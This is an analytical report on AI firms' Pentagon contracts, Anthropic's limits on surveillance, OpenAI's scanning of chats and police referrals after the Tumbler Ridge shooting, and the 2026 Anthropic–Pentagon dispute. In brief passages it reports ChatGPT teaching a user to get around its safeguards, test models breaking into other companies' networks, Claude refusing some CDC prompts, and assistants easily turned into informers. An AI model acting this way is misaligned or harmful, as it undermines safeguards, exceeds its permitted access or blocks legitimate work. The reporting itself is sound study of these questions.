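In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI tools for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic said it would build prototypes, adapt them with military data, and help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

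The public learned little more until September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of contract records. The outlet had sued for them with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government had blacked out large parts, but the rest showed that the Pentagon was buying advice as well as software.

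All four agreements included an information-sharing clause. The Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on its missions, threats and plans. The companies would comment on its AI strategy and tell it how well their models performed and what they expected future models to do. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI".

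In one clause that comes very close to safety research, the companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", because the Pentagon believed that they had developed advanced methods for predicting the dangers of their next models. Company safety teams do much of that predicting. They test whether a new model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and try to estimate when a later one will. In this case, the military wanted safety researchers' expertise as well as a product that their methods had improved.

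That only partly supports the claim about use, since forecasting what AI will be able to do isn't surveillance. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of data at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts had engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The passages the outlet quoted mention intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, but no tool for watching Americans. Later versions of the contracts added items that the government blacked out, so the records don't rule out such a tool.

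A second article, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), concerned an updated version of OpenAI's contract that defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a Pentagon draft whose wording it had rejected. The Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. Another record showed that OpenAI had accepted an update with the same version number on 6 February 2026.

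The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but they are inconclusive about whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply one. The request made sense for a military customer, because ordinary ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for an airstrike.

### Anthropic turns down police work

Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that Anthropic, by contrast, had recently refused to let contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE. They were a serious nuisance for some contractors because Claude was the only leading model cleared for certain top secret settings.

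The story came from two anonymous officials who were annoyed with Anthropic, and the company declined to comment. But the company's published policy fits their account. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* quoted the version in force at the time, which banned customers from tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. OpenAI prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which seems to allow any monitoring that the law authorises.

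The officials told Albergotti that Anthropic was passing moral judgement on how the police do their work. They also suspected that it enforced its rules selectively, for political reasons, and complained that it had never defined "domestic surveillance". The complaint about the definition was fair, because a contractor couldn't easily tell whether Claude was allowed to, for example, summarise the phone records of a single suspect whom the police had a warrant to monitor. The policy's wording seemed to forbid even such targeted surveillance.

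Albergotti added that traditional software doesn't come with such conditions, since an agency that buys Microsoft Office can use Excel to keep track of weapons or pencils. The comparison is partly fair for government purchasing, but an AI model, unlike Excel, can read a suspect's messages and suggest what they mean. Its maker then supplies some of the judgement in an investigation, and so has more reason to care what the investigation is for.

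This episode counts against the claim that safety researchers mainly want to help the police. Of the four companies with Pentagon contracts, Anthropic had the closest links to the safety community, and it was the only one that officials accused of obstructing surveillance. But Anthropic did not object to all spying, since Claude remained available to the intelligence agencies.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, prohibited predictive policing and monitoring in law enforcement investigations. It also prohibited using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate, so the analyst's list of protest organisers would plainly break the rules. But the policy, like an earlier version, let Anthropic agree different restrictions with a government customer if it judged the safeguards adequate, so the residents on the list were relying on the company's judgement.

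### Would someone else do it worse?

These contracts raised a political question, and also the personal question of whether a safety researcher should work at such a company, advise it, or stay away. The most common defence of taking part is probably that refusal changes nothing, because an agency turned down by a careful company will go to a careless one. Supporters of the Palantir deal added that the National Security Agency had its own computing clusters and would build a model if nobody sold it one.

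Later events support the first half of this argument. When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the other three companies quickly agreed to put their models on classified networks.

In September 2025, however, officials were complaining about Anthropic's refusal because they had no cleared substitute for Claude in some settings, so the refusal did hinder them. Each company that takes part also makes the next refusal less of an obstacle, because the government has one more supplier to turn to. Some critics would prefer an agency to build its own system, because an agency is less likely than a company to sell it to a foreign dictator.

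The argument's main weakness is that a supplier could use it to defend even a contract to identify protesters by their faces. It can justify doing acceptable work that others would do worse, but it doesn't help decide which work is acceptable.

A related defence is that insiders gain influence. A government will adopt AI with or without advice, and officials who have never heard a researcher explain how models fail may trust them too much. The information-sharing clauses gave the companies a formal way to provide that advice. The exceptions in Anthropic's contracts likewise gave it a say in how agencies used Claude. A company with no government customers would have no such say, and could hardly have refused the FBI's contractors as Anthropic did.

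But a company that influences a contract may still not know what happens under it. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren in 2026. After the Palantir deal, one suggestion was to have a few Anthropic employees with security clearance check how agencies used the model. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI.

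Secrecy also makes the exchange unequal. Researchers publish many of their methods, and an agency can apply them on a classified network without telling anyone. The researchers have no way to find out whether their work was used to catch a spy or to put a journalist on a watchlist.

Khlaaf, by now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects to the influence itself. She argues that a company advising the government on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest, and she would rather rely on independent assessors. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts tend to emphasise "self-beneficial skewed risks", such as an arms race or human extinction. In a 2026 Intercept podcast, *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable*, the reporter Sam Biddle complained that talk of AI's own motives lets executives escape blame.

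The conflict of interest is real, and good intentions don't remove it. The complaint about speculative risks has become less convincing. Khlaaf herself pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. She reasonably took this as grounds to doubt that the companies could design safeguards, but it is also the kind of event that safety researchers had been warning about.

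### Legitimate needs and later uses

Police also investigate crimes that almost everyone wants them to solve. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes a report, written with the Alan Turing Institute, that found AI-enabled crime was accelerating, particularly financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. The report called for an AI crime taskforce within the National Crime Agency. A UK government case study lists similar crimes and says officials wanted to examine new AI products before criminals found uses for them. On this view, researchers who refuse all police work leave the victims of these crimes less protected than they could have been.

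Much of that work requires no mass surveillance. A detective can trace a fraudster from one victim's bank records, and an analyst doesn't need to read anyone's messages to study how scammers might use a new model. Researchers who object to mass surveillance can still help with both.

The harder problem is that agencies find new uses for tools they already own. A town that installs cameras to find stolen cars can have them used for searches it never voted for. Flock, an American company, runs a network of AI-enabled cameras that local police use to track number plates. In *How Surveillance Firms Use ‘Democracy’ As a Cover for Serving ICE*, Cox (2025) notes that local police searched the network on behalf of ICE, and that a Texas sheriff's office searched it nationwide for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy.

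Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, answered that elected governments should decide what the company's technology is used for: "We rely on the democratic process". Insiders at Flock and Palantir told Cox that this answer was a way to avoid responsibility, and one called it "double speak". Langley has a point, since nobody elected Flock, but the company chose to build one searchable network, and the search for the woman in Texas would have been much harder without it.

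The AI companies also widened what their own rules allow one step at a time. OpenAI went from a ban on military use to a Pentagon contract in eighteen months. Its 2024 statement on national security left out the police, but its 2026 principles for national security partnerships also cover law enforcement and describe the change as an evolution in its approach. These steps don't prove that more will follow, but they do suggest that a researcher who joins a company because of its current limits should ask who can change them.

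### Rivals, complicity and weak safeguards

The companies relied most on the argument that democracies must keep up with their rivals. Anthropic wrote that democracies had to maintain technological leadership to protect against authoritarian misuse. If China's army and intelligence services use the best available AI and America's do not, America, which has elections and courts, may lose influence. Many people who fear a permanent dictatorship find this argument persuasive, and it makes refusing all military work look like helping the dictator.

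This argument supports defending networks and analysing foreign armies much better than it supports surveillance at home. Monitoring American protesters doesn't help the United States catch up with China, and if anything it sacrifices part of what is supposed to be worth defending. The argument also depends on the government staying democratic. A tool that one administration buys will still be available to the next, and Cox observes that successive American administrations have differed greatly in how they treat democratic limits.

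Other critics object to taking part whatever the consequences. Suchman told The Intercept that it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to a military system while claiming to have nothing to do with its weapons. During the argument over Palantir, another critic asked supporters to imagine that American analysts used Claude to produce a list, which a friendly despot then used to find, torture and kill tens of thousands of union activists. The critic asked whether supporters would then accept that the partnership had been a mistake.

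Some defenders replied, roughly, that catastrophic risks are the field's main business and that it can't also prevent every misuse by every government. That is a fair description of how to divide scarce effort, but it doesn't answer the charge of complicity, because the company in the example supplied the software and didn't merely fail to prevent the list.

Taking part may also lend legitimacy to work that doesn't deserve it. Engineers who would hesitate to build an intelligence tool may feel more comfortable doing so if a company known for caution has already built one. Seminars on "responsible AI" could teach officers when not to trust a model, or they could just provide reassuring language for budget requests. Nobody has measured either effect. The safety community's reputation can also discourage some uses of AI, because a refusal from a company known for caution carries weight.

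Khlaaf's most practical objection is that the safeguards don't work well enough. In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, she called the existing guardrails for surveillance and high-stakes decisions "deeply lacking" and doubted that companies unable to protect their systems in ordinary use could do so in complex military operations. Hall's tests support her point about surveillance, because models rarely refused a request that looked like routine software maintenance.

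One answer is that weak safeguards are a reason to do more safety research. Such research works against outsiders who try to trick a model, but it does much less against a customer that can ask the developer for fewer refusals.

### Screening 300 million people

Critics often say that AI is too unreliable for police and intelligence work, and safety researchers can reply that making it reliable is their job. A simple calculation shows why greater reliability wouldn't settle the argument.

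Suppose an agency screens 300 million people for 3,000 targets, using a tool that is right 99 per cent of the time for targets and non-targets alike. It will find 2,970 of the targets and miss 30. It will also wrongly flag 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 3 million people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand will be a target.

Suppose researchers improve the tool so that it wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of non-targets but still finds 99 per cent of targets. It would then flag about 30,000 innocent people instead of 3 million. The last row of the table assumes that an investigator spends ten hours on each flagged person and works 2,000 hours a year.

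| | Errs on 1% of non-targets | Errs on 0.01% of non-targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 2,970 | 2,970 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 3 million | About 30,000 |
| Flagged people who are targets | 0.1% | 9% |
| Investigators needed for one year | About 15,000 | About 165 |

The improvement spares nearly 3 million people an investigation, but 91 per cent of the people on the shorter list are still innocent. For half the people on it to be real targets, the tool would have to wrongly flag only about one non-target in 100,000.

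The improvement also makes the programme practical. Few agencies could assign 15,000 investigators to a list of almost entirely innocent people, but many could assign 165. The first tool's unreliability therefore protected the public, at least from an agency that intended to check its results. An agency willing to act on the list without checking would do far more harm with the first tool.

Both versions of the tool are still mass surveillance, because both need the records of all 300 million people.

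The agency might also keep its original 15,000 investigators. With the better tool, they could run about ninety separate searches, each for a different kind of target, such as smugglers, tax evaders or people likely to organise a strike. If every search were as accurate as the first, the ninety lists together would contain about 2.7 million wrongful flags, nearly as many as the bad tool produced.

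## 2025 to 2026: AI companies watch their users and report some to the police

AI companies also monitor their users without any agency asking them to. OpenAI uses software to scan what people write to ChatGPT, has staff read the conversations that the software flags, and reports some users to the police. It made more than 200 such reports between July and September 2026. Google DeepMind's anti-misuse team also bans accounts, but OpenAI's system has drawn particular attention because of a school shooting in Canada.

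### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI described the process in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Automated tools first analyse what users write and how they behave. Some are simple, such as blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. There are also classifiers, and reasoning models that can consider a whole exchange.

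Trained staff then look at the flagged conversation, the messages around it and the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. Users can appeal against a ban. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

Suppose a user writes that they are going to kill their brother. A classifier can flag the sentence, but it may not be able to distinguish whether the user is venting, drafting a play or planning a murder. A reviewer who reads the user's conversations from the past month has a better chance of judging correctly, but reading them intrudes on the user's privacy.

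The automated step fits the definition of mass surveillance because the software analyses messages without any prior suspicion of the people who wrote them. The human review is targeted. Together, the two steps resemble Ben Garfinkel's example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which spares most people a search by hand. But his argument depended on knowing how often the dog gives a false alarm, and OpenAI's April description included no error rate.

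In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI also announced updates that help the chatbot notice risk that emerges over time, not only in single messages. This should reduce mistakes about isolated remarks, but it means connecting things a person said on different occasions.

Safety monitoring is easy to confuse with other reasons for looking at people's chats, such as responding to a warrant or subpoena obtained by the police. OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' data in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62. In a police referral, the company starts the process itself, and no judge has examined the evidence.

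Companies also read chats to improve their products. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. These readers aren't looking for criminals, but users might object to them just as much.

Aggregate analysis is meant to avoid this. Software summarises many conversations, removes identifying details and shows staff only broad patterns, such as that many people want help with tax forms. It can't lead to a referral unless somebody can trace a pattern back to an account.

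### The August 2025 announcement

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it might report users to the police, in *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post mainly about users in mental distress. According to the post, a small team reviews the conversations of people who seem to be planning to harm others, and "may" tell the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI does not refer cases of self-harm, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

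Many users were furious. Al-Sibai complained in Futurism that OpenAI had buried the news, and she quoted someone who thought Stalin would have been delighted. Storyboard18 reported fears of "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home. It also pointed to a conflict with what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said about how private ChatGPT should feel.

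OpenAI's reason for not reporting suicidal users to the police also applies to some users with violent thoughts. A person frightened by an urge to hurt someone may badly need to talk about it, and may not do so if the police might be told. Violence, however, endangers someone else who never agreed to take the risk. That justifies treating the two cases differently, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence should be before a company calls the police.

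### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. She was found dead at the school, apparently by suicide.

OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. The Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reported that the company had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered telling the police.

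The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on that decision. The user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and an automated system flagged them. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but management decided against it. A spokesperson said the posts fell short of OpenAI's standard for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk" of serious injury to other people. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

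OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so it was not imminent in June in the ordinary sense. But the rule was badly suited to someone who might take months to act. Banning the user without a referral also meant that OpenAI lost sight of them and nobody else learned of the danger.

In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quoted the province's assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That may be true, but the police already knew the shooter. Israel National News reported that officers had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. Knowing that history, officers might have taken the chats very seriously, or they might have only added them to a file.

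A later report suggests a different failure. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), an American journalist obtained some of the conversations and found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. If so, the chatbot was not behaving as its developer intended. That is an alignment problem, and fixing it would not have required reporting users to the police.

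### What the company and the governments changed

OpenAI quickly changed its rules. By 26 February it had told the Canadian government that it would have reported the shooter's messages under its new policy, and it had promised further steps, according to *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

OpenAI also changed the wording of its public statements. In August 2025 it said it "may" refer an imminent threat of "serious physical harm" to the police. In April 2026 it said it "notif[ies]" them of an imminent and credible risk of "harm". Its criteria had become flexible enough to cover a user who never mentions a target, a method or a time. OpenAI kept the word "imminent", but if the new policy would have caught an account so long before the attack, the company must now interpret the word much more loosely.

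OpenAI also added responses that don't involve the police. Since May, adults have been able to nominate a friend or relative whom the company may alert, as described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if someone seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this kept happening. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that the chatbot would also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. This will limit what historians and novelists can get from it.

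Governments moved more slowly. Federal ministers met OpenAI and discussed possible regulation, according to The Gentle Light's *OpenAI's role in Tumbler Ridge case prompts regulatory questions*. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, blamed Parliament for never setting out what AI companies must do when their systems detect potentially dangerous behaviour. Seven months after the shooting, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, was still asking for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, The Canadian Press reported in *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

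Outsiders also had trouble finding out what had happened. Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In October the company went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the case (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI may have good legal grounds for both refusals. But it now volunteers living users' messages to the police while resisting requests that would help the public judge its most important decision not to report someone.

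### What the numbers show

OpenAI publishes some figures, mostly about the end of the process. The figures in this table for government requests and child-safety reports come from its *Trust & transparency* page.

| What OpenAI counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Police referrals over possible violence | July–September 2026 | More than 200 |
| Government requests for content | January–June 2026 | 146 |
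| Government requests for other user data | January–June 2026 | 620 |
| Emergency requests from governments | January–June 2026 | 28 |
| Child-safety reports | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |

Companies file far more reports about child safety than about anything else, but these go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit that passes them on to the police. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse images that they find, so they have much less discretion over these reports than over whether to refer a violent conversation.

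OpenAI's law enforcement policy allows it to disclose data if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the data is necessary to prevent it. In the second half of 2025, it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. Some requests may have been defective, or there may have been nothing to disclose. Even so, these figures, which cover different periods, suggest that OpenAI now approaches the police far more often than it gives them data in an emergency.

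OpenAI announced the 200 referrals in October without giving the number of accounts banned or chats ended at earlier stages, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI also left out which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests and how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without this information, the 200 referrals could reflect great restraint, a sharp increase or a large number of mistakes.

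OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories. One was a local television station's report on a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody, according to Rijo, and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

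The referral may have saved a child's life. But the farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty, and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies might show that the exchange was a story or that the chatbot encouraged him. Counting back 54 days puts the arrest around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter.

### Prevention, mistakes and silence

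The case for referring users to the police is strongest when a user describes a specific plan to attack someone. Few people would want a company to judge such a plan credible and close the account without telling anyone. The looser criteria that followed Tumbler Ridge are harder to defend. They should catch more people who are dangerous, but they will also catch more who aren't. Because attackers are so rare, even an accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people.

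Human review is supposed to remove those errors, but reviewers have limited time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. If OpenAI sets its software to flag more conversations without hiring more reviewers, each one will get less attention, and the company will either miss more real threats or report people on weaker evidence.

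OpenAI's incentives probably favour reporting. It may face a lawsuit and a national scandal if it fails to report a user who later kills someone, but if it reports a harmless user, most of the harm falls on that user, who may find armed officers at the door. A company that wants to protect itself would therefore set a lower threshold for reporting than one that gave equal weight to both mistakes.

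Chilled speech is the hardest harm to measure, because it consists of conversations that never take place. It could also undermine prevention, since someone who fears their own thoughts may stop confiding in ChatGPT, and then neither the chatbot nor a reviewer can steer them towards help. A determined attacker can avoid the monitoring by using a model that runs on a private computer.

OpenAI could settle some of these doubts by publishing how many conversations its staff read and how many referrals the police found to involve no real threat. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to including account bans or referral counts by country. There is a good case for reporting specific and credible plans, but until OpenAI publishes such figures, the case for trusting a private company with flexible criteria is much weaker.

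### Are these AI safety tools?

User monitoring is better evidence for the claim about use than most of the security contracts, because the tools are meant to watch people. It also complicates the earlier argument that police and intelligence work is very unlikely to be the largest use of alignment methods by number of users. If the software checks every ChatGPT conversation, it affects as many people as ChatGPT itself, even though the police hear about very few of them.

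It is less clear how much of this comes from AI safety research. Social media companies were using blocklists, hash-matching and human moderators before ChatGPT existed. Reasoning models that judge conversations against a written policy draw more on alignment research, because they depend on the same training that makes chatbots follow instructions. Staff who screen for biological weapons count as part of the AI safety community, but colleagues who look for a teenager with a rifle are doing something closer to ordinary moderation, because AI doesn't make the rifle any deadlier.

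It also matters who is watching. OpenAI can close an account, but it can't search a house or imprison anyone, and its customers can leave. Those limits no longer protect users once OpenAI reports them to the police, because it can't control what the police do next. In the Brazilian case, the information passed through the FBI to another country's government. A report about a user in a dictatorship could be far more dangerous, since officials there might treat a furious message about the president as a violent threat.

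A company could also use the same tools to look for other things. The experiment by Jeong and colleagues, in which a simple change of instructions turned most AI assistants into informers, suggests that this would be technically easy. OpenAI's usage policies already prohibit "illicit activity" and "destruction of property", which might cover some civil disobedience. OpenAI refers people to the police only over a risk of harm to others, but it set that restriction itself and has already loosened its criteria once.

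### AI as critical infrastructure

*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026), published in The American Prospect, reported that AI industry groups had spent months lobbying the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that dams, nuclear facilities and hospitals already have. According to Boguslaw, the designation would make it easier for AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange information about American citizens.

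The supporters' stated reason for treating AI as a critical sector of its own is that almost every other critical sector has come to rely on it, which has nothing to do with dissent. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation made this argument in a 20-page report that also asked for a national security memorandum from the president. Boguslaw acknowledges that recent failures of banking and aviation software might seem to support extra protection. The failures reportedly resulted from hurried repairs to weaknesses that AI had found.

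Boguslaw's sources nevertheless expected the designation to be used largely to increase surveillance of individual critics of AI. This is a prediction about how officials and companies would use a new power, and the stated reasons don't prove it, but the worry is reasonable. Data centres have become unpopular across the United States, and activists demonstrated in Times Square against Anthropic's stock market flotation the day before the article appeared. A company's security staff could easily come to see protest organisers as a threat to infrastructure, and the company may also hold those organisers' conversations with its chatbot.

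Americans for Responsible Innovation usually campaigns for stricter rules on AI companies, which makes it an odd example of an industry lobby and makes the episode more relevant to AI safety. If Boguslaw's sources are right, people who wanted to make AI safer unintentionally helped give the police a new source of information, much as Chen feared.

But the two aims can be separated. To protect a bank or an airport from hackers, companies and agencies need to share malicious code, newly discovered weaknesses and the addresses of attacking computers. They rarely need to know who is planning a demonstration or what that person asked a chatbot.

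## 2026: Anthropic refuses to permit mass surveillance of Americans

In February 2026, Anthropic risked all its business with the American government rather than drop a contract term that forbade mass surveillance of Americans. The lawsuits that followed made much of the private correspondence public. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

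### "All lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies were already using Claude when they began using a special version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. By January 2026, the rules for the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system chooses a target and attacks it without a human decision.

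Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two prohibitions. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts, and the monitoring software could not block anything. If an analyst had used Claude to profile a million Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed making Claude available on GenAI.mil, a military platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". This term, also worded "any lawful use", lets a government customer do anything the law permits, so only Congress or the courts can impose further limits. In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put the term into every contract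 for AI services and promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. This was a large concession, because neither prohibition covered targeted surveillance of individual Americans or any surveillance of foreigners.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to March. Lin describes their negotiations as consistently respectful. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept.

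Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence contracts. Alternatively, the government might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close"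 to a deal.

### The Pentagon's fear of a supplier's veto

Michael made the government's written case in a four-page memorandum. Its most serious point was that an army can't depend on a tool if the supplier decides when the army may use it. Michael later said that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander might then have had to wait for an executive's answer during an operation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, stated the principle in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*: "Military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief".

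Refusing in advance to sell a product for certain purposes is different from overruling an elected government in the middle of a war, which few people would want a software company to do. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut it down, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

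That is possible in principle, and alignment researchers have long warned that nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The risk is a good reason to test every supplier's models, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

The government also relied on two incidents. In 2025, Claude had refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later, in a conversation with a contractor, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin gave this little weight, because Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The appeals court in Washington, which heard a parallel case, thought the dispute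 had left the military unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

The underlying disagreement was about whom Claude should obey. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had explained that the company trains Claude to respect values such as "individual privacy and political freedom". Anthropic considers this part of making the model safe, but a general could see it as a reason the model might refuse an order. Lawfare reported that the government feared undisclosed guardrails that reflected the company's private view of morality. The government was complaining that alignment had made a model obey someone else, whereas critics of alignment research worry that it will make AI obey the state.

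### Too unreliable, or wrong?

Anthropic gave two kinds of reasons for its prohibitions, and often gave both at once.

One reason was that Claude wasn't good enough. Amodei told the Pentagon that the model could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also warned that using it for domestic surveillance might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In January he wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and were not "second-guessing" the military's expertise. Lin's March ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, similarly summarised the company's position as being that Claude was "not ready" for either use.

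The other reason was ethical. Amodei argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that in a few cases AI can undermine democratic values. In an essay published in January, he called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

If Claude never made a mistake, much of the objection to autonomous weapons would disappear, although some people would still want a human to make the decision to kill. The objection to mass surveillance would become stronger, because greater accuracy makes such surveillance more practical, as in the earlier example of an agency screening 300 million people.

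Anthropic therefore needs the ethical argument to justify a lasting ban on mass surveillance, because if it relied only on Claude's unreliability, it would have to abandon the ban as the model improved. Its lawyers eventually separated the two arguments. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes an October petition in which the company said that Claude was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare and that the law on mass surveillance was outdated.

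Amodei may have emphasised reliability in the negotiations because it was more diplomatic. A supplier has the expertise to say that its own product isn't ready, but if it says that the law is too weak, it is telling the government how to behave. The legal argument also makes the ban partly conditional, because if Congress prohibited the kinds of surveillance that worried Anthropic, "all lawful uses" would no longer include them.

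### OpenAI's agreement and Barak's defence of it

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei described the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater". As the head of a rival company, he had a reason to criticise the deal.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, gave a more favourable account in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. Speaking for himself, he wrote that if someone had to build AI for weapons or spying, he would prefer it not to be OpenAI. He also called the possible designation of Anthropic "terrible".

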